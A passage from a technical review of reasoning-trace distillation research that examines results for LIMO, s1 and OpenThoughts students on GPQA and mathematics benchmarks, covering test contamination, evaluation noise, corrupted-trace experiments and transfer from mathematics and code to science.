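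Of the seven tests, only Minerva and GPQA Diamond include science questions. LIMO-v1 gained an average of 11.2 points on these two and 24.6 on the five mathematics tests, so an average over all seven would overstate how well the training transferred from mathematics to science.

Minerva consists of 272 problems from university courses, on topics from differential equations to astronomy and solid-state chemistry. LIMO's 3.7-point gain on it amounts to about ten questions, less than one standard error. This small gain is weak evidence about LIMO's reasoning, because stronger reasoning models did little better and Minerva seems poorly suited to detecting improvement. In the same comparison, o1-preview scored 47.1%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 39.0%, below the Qwen model without special training in reasoning.

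### The gain on GPQA Diamond

On GPQA Diamond, the base model answered 95 questions correctly and LIMO-v1 answered 132. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the two averages, is 4.9 points. The gain is therefore 3.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 28 points. s1's best gain on the same test was 2.1 standard errors, and at least 15% of its training data was science. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields scored 69.7%, a figure Muennighoff and colleagues take from OpenAI.

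This was the strongest early evidence that traces about mathematics alone can improve answers to science questions. The training set contained no science and no multiple-choice questions, so the student could not have learned the subject or the format from it. The gain is also unlikely to come from fixing a formatting problem in the base model, which already scored 48%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the result doesn't show which sciences improved. Only 19 of the 198 questions are about biology, so the whole gain of 37 questions could have come from physics and chemistry, where calculation matters more.

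The score comes from a single attempt at each question with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The usual alternative is sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding was standard for models that write short answers but suits reasoning models badly. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that its own series of reasoning models generally does better with sampling. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that greedy decoding sent a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into endless repetition, which explains why its average scores under the two methods differed by 12 to 18 points. The scores of a Qwen mathematics model in the same experiments differed by at most 1.7 points.

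If LIMO-v1 had the same repetition problem, its true gain would be larger than the team reported. But a greedy run can also score above a model's average by chance. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran LIMO-v2 eighty times with sampling on the 30 problems of AIME25. The sampled runs averaged 54.1% and ranged from 33.3% to 70.0%. The one greedy run scored 63.3%, nine points above that average.

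Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either, because small numerical differences in the software can change which token ranks highest. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeating a greedy run with identical settings changed 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes on school mathematics problems. The same rate on GPQA Diamond would change two to five answers, with gains and losses mostly cancelling out. The effect could be larger for a reasoning model, because a long trace has more places where two runs can diverge.

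### Retests of the GPQA result

Other groups have tested the released model and trained new student models on the same data. Their results support a gain, but mostly a smaller one than the paper reported.

OpenThoughts, a collaboration that builds open reasoning datasets, tested the released LIMO model alongside its own. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* lists LIMO's score on GPQA Diamond as 58.1%, which is 17 fewer correct answers than the LIMO team reported. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, these tests used sampling and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The testers averaged five runs for AIME but not for GPQA. The 58.1% score is 10 points, or two standard errors, above the LIMO team's score for the base model. In February 2025, GAIR-NLP itself had cited outside evaluations that found a ten-point improvement on GPQA.

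A gap of 8.6 points between two scores for one model is not unusual for this test. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model also has two scores that differ by 8.2 points: 57.6% in the earlier table and 65.8% in a later one, in OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker2 32B*.

Huang and Guo (2025) repeated the training in *Input-Time Scaling*. Their student, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used LIMO's data, scored 53.5% on GPQA with greedy decoding, answering only 11 more questions correctly than the LIMO team's base model. They trained three more students on the same problems and solutions, but added a short description of an invented character to each problem. The character fitted the problem in one version, was unrelated to it in another, and came from a randomly chosen field in the third. They tested every student on GPQA questions with and without such descriptions. The students'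 average scores across the four forms of the test ranged from 51.5% to 66.0%.

All four students learned from the same mathematics, yet their average scores differed by more than 14 points. Huang and Guo think that irrelevant text discourages a model from learning shortcuts, so the added descriptions may have caused some of this spread. Some may also be ordinary variation between training runs, but they trained each student only once and so can't separate the two. Either way, the 66.7% from a single LIMO student is a poor guide to what another would score.

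Another part of Huang and Guo's experiment is better evidence for transfer than the original result. They took a random thousand traces from the mathematics part of a later OpenThoughts dataset, requiring only that each trace state a final answer in the usual form. They did not check whether the answer was correct. A student trained on these traces scored 66.7% on GPQA, the same as LIMO-v1. With the three kinds of added description and four forms of the test, they obtained 16 scores from these data, all between 61.6% and 72.2%. Even the lowest is more than 13 points above the LIMO team's score for the base model.

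The two sets of traces came from different teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of careful selection. It does show that mathematics traces can produce a large gain on a science test without careful selection. The LIMO hypothesis requires well-designed demonstrations, and a random sample from a dataset with unchecked answers hardly meets that requirement.

### A disputed score for OpenThoughts-114k

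The LIMO team used its comparison with OpenThoughts-114k to argue that careful selection beats quantity. The student it trained on that dataset scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, five points below the base model. OpenThoughts' own student, trained from the same base model on the same dataset, scored 61.6%, and 63.5% in the later table. The gap between 42.9% and 61.6% is 18.7 points, equal to LIMO-v1's whole gain on this test. That is 3.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in a single run.

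The lower figure is surprising because a model trained on 4,000 worked science questions should not have become worse at science. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenThoughts-114k has about 89,000 mathematics problems, 20,000 programming tasks, 4,000 science questions and 1,000 puzzles.

Endless repetition under greedy decoding may explain the OpenThoughts student's losses in the LIMO team's table. On AIME24, AMC23 and CHMath, which have few problems, the team averaged several sampled attempts, and the student beat the base model by 17 to 47 points. On the other seven tests the team used one greedy attempt, and the results ranged from an 11-point gain to an 18-point loss. The largest loss was on GradeSchool. A model that has improved greatly at olympiad problems should not forget elementary arithmetic, but endless repetition would produce this pattern. The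 evidence is circumstantial, because the three sampled tests are also hard competitions, where long reasoning helps most. The team's training settings may also have contributed.

If OpenThoughts' figures are right, LIMO's advantage in science over a dataset 140 times its size disappears. In OpenThoughts' first table, where both models were tested in the same way, the model trained on LIMO scored 58.1% on GPQA and the model trained on the larger dataset scored 61.6%. The difference is seven questions, well within the noise. LIMO's 817 mathematics problems would then be about as good for GPQA as 114,000 mixed ones. That would still be remarkable, but it would not support the claim that a small, carefully selected set does better.

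### Trace quality and problem difficulty

The team also tested which features of LIMO mattered. To test the quality of the traces, it took 500 problems for which it had several correct solutions by different models, sorted the solutions into five quality levels, and trained one student model on each level. Scores on AIME24 and MATH500 rose with every level. Since all the solutions were correct, the differences must come from something other than the answers. But the scoring rules favour long solutions, and some models may have written most of the highly rated ones. The experiment therefore does not show whether good organisation, length or the choice of teacher model raised the scores.

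The test of difficulty compared three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. One set came from the two easiest levels of the MATH collection, one from its three harder levels, and one from past AIME contests. Changing only the problems raised the AIME24 score by 16 points, or about five problems, to 51.5%. However, the hardest set was also the most similar to the test, since both came from AIME. The model trained on past AIME problems also scored 91.2% on MATH500, without training on any problems from the MATH collection. That result is easier to attribute to difficulty, although both tests are competition mathematics.

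A further experiment for LIMO-v2 varied the number of training examples. Training on 400 examples raised the AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.5%, while 800 gave 63.3% and 2,000 gave 69.6%. The team emphasises the diminishing returns, and the first few hundred examples did produce most of the gain. But the largest set gave the best score, even though each larger set added solutions with lower quality ratings.

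### The importance of the base model

The most direct test of the hypothesis used an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but whose pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and programming. After fine-tuning on LIMO-v1, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME24 and the newer one 57.1%. After fine-tuning on LIMO-v2, they scored 9.2% and 63.3% on AIME24, and 65.2% and 95.6% on MATH500. The fine-tuned Qwen1.5 did worse on both tests than Qwen2.5 did before fine-tuning.

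The same examples helped one model far more than the other, as the hypothesis predicts. Model size also matters. After training on LIMO-v2, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME24, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%. These results establish that the base model is decisive, but not that its knowledge is the reason. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have included many worked solutions, or even some of the test problems.

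Both of these comparisons are about mathematics. The most useful comparison for science is in *NaturalThoughts*, by Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on LIMO's 817 examples and on a random thousand traces from their own collection, which covers subjects from engineering and medicine to law. The Llama model comes from a different company than LIMO's usual base model and is a quarter of its size. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for both sets.

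Training on LIMO raised Llama's score on GPQA Diamond from 29.0% to 34.0%, averaged over 24 attempts per question. Training on the thousand mixed traces instead raised it to 37.1%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so both the 5-point gain and the 3-point difference between the two sets could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas. Llama scored 47.7% before training, 55.1% after training on LIMO and 56.6% after training on the mixed traces, which cover many subjects. LIMO's 7.4-point gain is many times the standard error and more than four fifths of the gain from the mixed traces, although LIMO contains only mathematics. Mathematics makes up about 11% of the test's questions, so even a 20-point rise in mathematics would add only about 2 points to the total. Most of LIMO's gain therefore probably came from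 other subjects, although several of them, such as physics, chemistry and engineering, also involve a lot of calculation.

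## Checks on the early results during 2025

The gains of s1 and LIMO have several possible explanations besides better reasoning. The pretraining data of Qwen2.5, the base model for both, might have included the test problems. The tests might be too small to measure a gain reliably, or the fine-tuned models might have copied the style of careful reasoning without reasoning any better. The gains might also be real but limited to large models. Researchers examined all these possibilities during 2025, though almost entirely with mathematics tests.

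### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the opening of each test problem and checked whether they could complete it word for word. One MATH500 problem is to count the whole numbers *n* above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

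The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two tests date from 2025, after Qwen2.5's release. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of these too. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's pretraining data included the older tests, probably with worked solutions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on competitions soon after they take place, also found strong signs of contamination in AIME24 across many leading models.

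Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model behind s1 and LIMO, but they found that larger models recall more. In the later Qwen3 family, base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 22%, 32% and 44% of the MATH500 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has therefore probably memorised at least as much as the 7-billion-parameter version.

This weakens the evidence from s1's and LIMO's scores on MATH500 and AIME24, and from LIMO's score on AMC23. s1's most statistically secure result was its gain on MATH500, the test with the most evidence of contamination.

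Contamination can explain a student's gain over its base model only if fine-tuning makes memorised answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues showed that training can have roughly this effect. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RL with random rewards, which carried no information about mathematics, its MATH500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

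Part of the MATH500 rise came from learning the format. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on plain questions but only 50.6% in the usual chat format, so it could gain about 20 points just by getting used to that format. This objection applies less to s1 and LIMO, which started from a model already trained for chat. The 7-billion-parameter version of that model scored about 72% in both formats.

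Wu and colleagues did not test GPQA, which was released early enough that it could have been in Qwen2.5's training data. Their closest evidence comes from Minerva, which includes university science questions and on which they found almost no sign of memorisation. But a model can memorise one benchmark without the other, so this result is limited evidence about GPQA.

One experiment tested how much deliberate contamination could raise scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean reasoning traces, which raised its GPQA score from 32.2% to 40.3%. When they added half the questions from GPQA and five other tests to the training data, with a stronger model's solutions, the score reached 49.6%. Contamination added about nine points, roughly as much as the clean training, but less than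 four points with a Llama model of similar size. Leaked questions in pretraining probably have a weaker effect, because they are a tiny part of the data and may come without full solutions.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the contamination with ten published methods, which mostly check whether a model is unusually confident about text it was trained on. They measured how often each method ranked a question from the training data above one that was not in it, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best method reached 89% just after the contaminated fine-tuning. A short period of RL on clean data then made every method less accurate, although most of the inflated test scores remained. When they contaminated a finished reasoning model instead, almost all the methods did little better than guessing, because the model also became more confident about similar questions it had not been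 trained on.

A clean result from such a detector would therefore offer little reassurance about GPQA. A better check for the fine-tuning stage is to search the published s1 and LIMO datasets for test questions, which anyone can do, but nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's pretraining data. The alternative is to test the model on questions written after the base model's release, which AIME25 provides for mathematics.

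### Repeated runs and AIME25

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested a range of small reasoning models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They first ran nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed, the number that controls the random sampling of tokens. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the largest on AIME24 and AMC23. In their final comparison, most standard deviations on AIME were between 3 and 6 points.

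Hardware and evaluation software also affected scores. One model's AIME24 score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters with different hardware. s1.1-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, scored 22.2% in one evaluation program and 17.7% in another, with the same settings and seeds. Many published gains are no larger than these differences. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME24.

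They did not retest LIMO or the 32-billion-parameter s1 models, so s1.1-7B is the closest substitute. The table compares it with its base model and with two models trained on larger sets of DeepSeek-R1 traces, Bespoke-Stratos (17,000 traces) and OpenThinker (114,000). Each score is the average of ten runs for AIME and AMC23, or three runs for the other tests, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

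| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B | Bespoke-Stratos-7B | OpenThinker-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 30.5 ± 6.2 |
| AIME25 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |
| AMC23 | 52.8 ± 4.8 | 59.5 ± 3.7 | 60.2 ± 4.9 | 71.4 ± 3.9 |
| MATH500 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 84.7 ± 0.5 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |
| Minerva | 34.9 ± 1.0 | 37.5 ± 1.1 | 39.1 ± 1.3 | 37.9 ± 3.8 |
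| OlympiadBench | 38.7 ± 1.0 | 48.2 ± 1.4 | 51.9 ± 1.1 | 55.6 ± 1.4 |

s1.1-7B gained 6.7 points on AIME24 and 13.7 on AIME25. If the gains came from retrieving memorised answers, they should have been larger on the older test. This is the best reply to the contamination objection, at least for mathematics. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from rerunning the models to about 2 points for the AIME25 gain, so lucky draws can't explain it. The choice of 30 problems adds further uncertainty, but s1.1-7B also beat its base model on the other five tests.

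LIMR, an RL-trained model whose name is easily confused with LIMO, scored 10 points above its base model on AIME24 but about a point below it on AIME25. Several other RL-trained models in the comparison also made gains that did not carry over. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT on reasoning traces generalises better than the RL methods of the time.

They also compared s1.1-7B with its base model when each had several attempts at a problem. On AIME24, its advantage was 5.7 points for pass@1 and 13.5 for pass@10. On AIME25, it was 11.9 and 10.4 points. If fine-tuning had only made s1.1-7B more reliable on problems that the base model sometimes solved, the advantage should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew. That happened with DeepScaleR, an RL-trained model whose advantage on AIME24 fell from 9.0 points to 0.2. So s1.1-7B seems to solve some problems that its base model rarely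 or never does, although ten attempts are too few to show that the base model can't solve them at all.

The smallest gain was 2.6 points, or about seven questions, on Minerva, the only one of the six tests with science questions. LIMO's gain on Minerva was similar. OpenThinker was trained on over a hundred times as many traces and did hardly better, so the test itself may again be limiting the results.

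### Corrupted traces

s1's training had worked even though many of its traces ended in wrong answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested directly what a student needs from its traces. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

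The team damaged the content of some versions by replacing a share of the digits with random ones, or by deleting sentences containing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". It also trained a student on a similar number of traces that reached wrong answers. To damage the structure in other versions, the team used a language model to divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. The team left the tidy solution after each trace unchanged.

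| Training traces | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All checking phrases removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 85.6 | 33.3 | 62.3 |
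| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

The average also includes AMC23 and OlympiadBench. Li and colleagues report the base model's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2. Training on traces with wrong answers kept almost three quarters of the gain, while shuffling all the steps removed most of it. AIME24 and AMC23 have so few problems that the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The small losses from wrong answers and missing phrases could therefore be chance, but the losses from completely scrambled structure are too large to be chance.

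The students trained on scrambled traces still sounded like reasoning models. Those trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Those trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". A model can thus learn the words used in checking without learning to check. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same failure in chatbots, but here it occurred only when the order of the reasoning made no sense.

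Li and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Scrambling a third of the steps in any of the three ways lowered the average score by only 3 to 4 points, about as much as damaging the content did. Randomising every digit did more harm than any damage to structure.

The version with 70% random digits also keeps more information than that figure suggests. Where the right digit is predictable, it still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, against 0.07 for each of the other nine. A student that learned these odds exactly would still give the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student learns to write random digits. This may explain why the average fell from 62.0% to 2.7% between the two versions.

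The results are still evidence against the suspicion that students learn only a style. The order that matters is logical order, in which a check follows the step it checks, and that order is part of the substance of reasoning. A further experiment suggests that learning this order requires little new knowledge. Li and colleagues trained some students with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, here fewer than 5% of the total. These students did about as well as those whose parameters were all trained.

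If students learn an orderly procedure, it might help them in any subject, but nearly all of these tests were in mathematics or programming. Li and colleagues did check whether training on 17,000 mathematics and programming traces harmed other abilities. On a set of school science questions, the base model scored 49.4%, and the fully trained students scored 49.0% with DeepSeek-R1's traces and 49.5% with QwQ's. In early 2026, an experiment with traces from an arithmetic game further examined whether a learned procedure helps in other subjects.

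Those scores appear to show no transfer to science at all, but the base model's low score on school questions suggests a problem with the testing method. The same model scores about 49% on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond. If the method did not let the models write out their reasoning, better reasoning could not have raised their scores.

### What s1's longer answers prove

s1's developers also presented evidence of a different kind: a graph in which accuracy rose as the model spent more tokens on its reasoning. OpenAI had shown a similar graph for o1, so the resemblance suggested that s1 had acquired the same ability. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the effects of training, cutting answers short and adding "Wait", using s1 and four other models on AIME24.

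s1's rising accuracy curve came mainly from cutting answers short. When a program stops a model early, problems that need long solutions fail first, so accuracy falls as the limit tightens. Plotted against the limit, that decline looks like improvement from more thinking. Two ordinary Qwen models with no training on long traces, including s1's own base model, showed the same curve, so it isn't evidence that s1 learned anything from its thousand examples.

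Adding "Wait" had erratic effects. s1 solved one of two problems with one added "Wait", and solved only the other with two. Its accuracy stayed fairly steady up to the fourth "Wait" and then fluctuated. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model repeated its previous answer about 98% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

Most of s1's improvement on AIME24 came from training alone, so this criticism affects only a small part of it. The criticism matters more for science, where s1's gain was significant only with budget forcing. Wu tested only the 30 AIME24 problems, so the results don't show that budget forcing fails on GPQA. Still, the smaller GPQA gain from training alone is the safer figure.

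### Small students

s1 and LIMO both used a base model with 32 billion parameters. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics traces by DeepSeek-R1, in sets of 8,000 to 220,000. They averaged the scores on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500.

After training on 8,000 traces, every model did worse than before. Google's Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 50% to 45%. More data reversed the decline in most models. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. The two smallest models never recovered, even with 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B ended at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma at 15%, down from 24%.

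Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulated errors. The Qwen models quickly learned to write like their teacher. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of responses that included checking or reconsidering rose from under 5% to about 75%, and in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. Every added step is another chance to make a mistake, so longer reasoning helps only if the checks catch more errors than the extra steps introduce. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its errors completes 20 steps correctly 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

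To test this explanation, the team used random arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 30%. One problem reduced to adding 59, 71 and 60 to 11,250. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 11,440 in a few lines. After training, it wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290, which is 10 too low. It checked its work several times, repeated the error each time and answered 11,430. A version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work repeatedly but got the sum right.

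The results conflict with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that a thousand traces improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all six tests. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Luo and colleagues cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, half the limit in the other study, which penalises a model that has just learned to write at length. They also increased the batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment of the model, from 8 for the smallest set to 128 for the two largest, but kept the same learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Every student went through 3,000 to 4,000 adjustments, but those based on only eight traces would have been much noisier. Some of the apparent benefit of more data could therefore have come from larger batches.

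The same study also provides the best evidence against the pessimistic reading. Luo and colleagues continued training three of the small Qwen models with RL on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Models first trained on 8,000 traces still scored lower than those that had received RL without any traces. But models first trained on 128,000 traces improved faster and finished with much higher scores than those without traces. This was true even of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the traces alone had made worse. After RL, it scored 13% above the version that had received RL without traces, though the paper's loose wording could also mean 13% above the original model.

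All of these tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether very small students also get worse at science. Somewhat larger students can improve at science. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clean traces raised GPQA scores by about 8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and almost 10 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

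## Larger distilled datasets and what they add, 2025

While s1 and LIMO tested how little data is enough, other groups distilled hundreds of thousands of traces. If a few examples only bring out knowledge a model already has, larger datasets should soon stop helping. They kept helping in mathematics, but in science the benefit depended on the size of the student model, the subjects in the training data and the test.

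### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. For each reasoning problem, a model from partway through R1's training generated several responses, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 900 times as many as s1K.

Very little of the data described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is science. The paper lists 395,285 mathematics examples, 211,129 programming examples and 177,812 general tasks such as writing and translation. Only 10,124 examples, or 1.3%, come under "STEM", a category separate from mathematics and programming.

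The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME24 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. s1 scored 56.7% and 59.6% with budget forcing, and 50.0% and 56.6% without it. The student's lead over s1's better scores is about five questions on each test. Five of AIME24's 30 problems is only 1.3 standard errors, but other results support a real benefit in mathematics. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests, the 7-billion-parameter student trained on 114,000 traces beat the one trained on a thousand by 7.5 points on MATH500, more than three standard errors. In the s1 paper, however, a student trained on 59,000 examples did no better than the one trained on s1K.

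A difference of five questions on GPQA is half a standard error. s1.1, trained on a thousand R1 traces, scored 63.6%, slightly more than the student model trained on 800,000 examples. At this model size, then, far more mathematics and programming data produced little or no measurable gain in science. The comparison doesn't test the effect of adding science data on that scale.

### How OpenThoughts built its third dataset

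OpenThoughts, the collaboration behind the 114,000-trace dataset in LIMO's comparison, released a third dataset in June 2025. Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments to design it. In a typical experiment, they generated 31,600 examples in one subject (mathematics, programming or science), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and tested the model in all three. They worked through six design choices in order and usually kept the option with the best overall average.

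The table shows how these choices affected students trained on science data. The score is the average across GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, a set of 515 questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

| Stage | Option adopted | Science average (%) | Alternative | Science average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Organic chemistry textbooks | 45.3 | Weakest source, a biology dataset | 21.1 |
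| Number of sources | Best two | 44.8 | Best sixteen | 40.3 |
| Choice of questions | Those to which a language model gives the longest answers | 50.9 | Random | 44.6 |
| Traces per question | Sixteen | 49.7 | One | 47.5 |
| Filtering of answers | None (random traces) | 48.8 | Only those a language model judged correct | 46.4 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | 48.0 | DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 |

The large effects come from the questions. In science, neither the number of traces per question nor the choice between these two teachers clearly mattered, since differences of one or two points are within the noise. Filtering out wrong answers did not help in any subject, which is consistent with s1's success with a dataset in which almost half the answers were wrong.

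QwQ-32B was the better teacher in mathematics and programming, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores almost nine points higher on GPQA and slightly higher on average across twelve tests. Guha and colleagues also report that a student trained on s1K's questions with traces by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 51.5% on GPQA, 12 points below s1.1, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. CHIMERA, a synthetic dataset from 2026, led to another test of how much the teacher matters, which used newer traces for OpenThoughts problems.

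Mathematics data also raised the science average, sometimes by more than science data did. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, students trained only on mathematics averaged 53.2%, compared with 48.0% for those trained only on science. The science average includes JEEBench, which has mathematics questions as well as physics and chemistry, so the mathematics-trained students' score does not measure only transfer to science.

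### Returns from 1.2 million examples

The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Each question has sixteen traces, so the science part covers only about 6,000 different questions. OpenThinker3-7B, the student model trained on the full dataset, scored 53.3% on AIME25 and 53.7% on GPQA Diamond.

Guha and colleagues also trained the same base model on 100,000 of these examples. Increasing the number of examples from 100,000 to 1.2 million raised the AIME24 score from 54.3% to 69.0% and the AIME25 score from 41.0% to 53.3%, but the GPQA score rose only from 51.0% to 53.7%. Their scaling curves, which start at 316 examples, also show a clearer trend in mathematics and programming than in science. The curves have dips and jumps that retraining did not fully explain.

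Training on a larger distilled dataset did not improve performance on Humanity's Last Exam. On 512 of its multiple-choice questions, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2% and its base model scored 12.7%. Both scores are too low to provide much information about scientific reasoning, but they rule out a large gain.

The OpenThoughts project's main claim for science is a 20.5-point lead on GPQA over DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. That lead was calculated from a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model, but an appendix to the same paper gives 48.8%, averaged over 43 runs, which reduces the lead to about five points. Li and colleagues at Meta found DeepSeek's model ahead, at 49.1% against 46.9% for a student trained on OpenThoughts3. This may be because they limited responses to 16,384 tokens, half the limit in the OpenThoughts tests.

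Guha and colleagues report that training on 100,000 examples raised the base model's GPQA score by 27.3 points, which implies a base score of 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues measured 34.1% for the same base model. About ten points of the reported gain may therefore come from the model learning to give answers in the required format.

### Code traces as a substitute for science traces

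Guha and colleagues noticed throughout their experiments that training in one subject improved scores in others. To test whether this benefit would persist in a mixed dataset, they chose a strong science dataset and two programming datasets of about 31,000 examples each. The programming datasets produced similar programming scores but very different GPQA scores. They then mixed the science dataset with each programming dataset separately.

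| Training data | GPQA Diamond (%) | JEEBench (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science only | 48.8 | 48.7 | 21.8 |
| Code set A only | 47.3 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| Code set B only | 36.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Science and code set A | 52.7 | 50.4 | 20.2 |
| Science and code set B | 52.7 | 51.1 | 20.7 |

Training on code set A, which contained no science, brought the GPQA score to within three questions of the score from science data. This is transfer in the strict sense, and the gain is large even when measured from the higher estimate of the base model's score, 34.1%. Set A alone gave a GPQA score 10.6 points higher than set B alone, but the two sets gave equal scores when combined with science data.

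Transfer therefore seems to substitute for in-domain data. The right programming traces can give a developer who has no science traces much of the benefit, but choosing programming data for its effect on science does not improve GPQA scores if the developer already has good science traces. This would make sense if both kinds of data mainly helped the student do the same things, such as working through a problem at length and then committing to an answer.

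The difference between the two programming datasets disappeared in the mixture, but Guha and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the gains from transfer did too. Both mixtures scored 3.9 points higher on GPQA than the science data alone, so the programming data may still have contributed something. However, that gain is within the noise, and the mixtures were also twice as large as the science data. The team did not train a student on 62,000 science examples for comparison.

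The difference between the two code sets may have had little to do with reasoning. The paper says set A has the longest answers and set B the shortest, but its detailed results match the reverse. If those results are right, the shorter answers were better for science. A student model trained on very long programming traces might more often reach the output limit before finishing a science question, or fail to end with an answer letter. A few thousand science examples would probably correct either fault, which would explain why the gap disappeared so completely.

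Adding science data to the mixtures also cut the LiveCodeBench score by more than half, but scores on two other programming tests barely changed. A formatting problem therefore seems a more likely cause of the drop than a loss of programming ability.

### Random traces against selected ones

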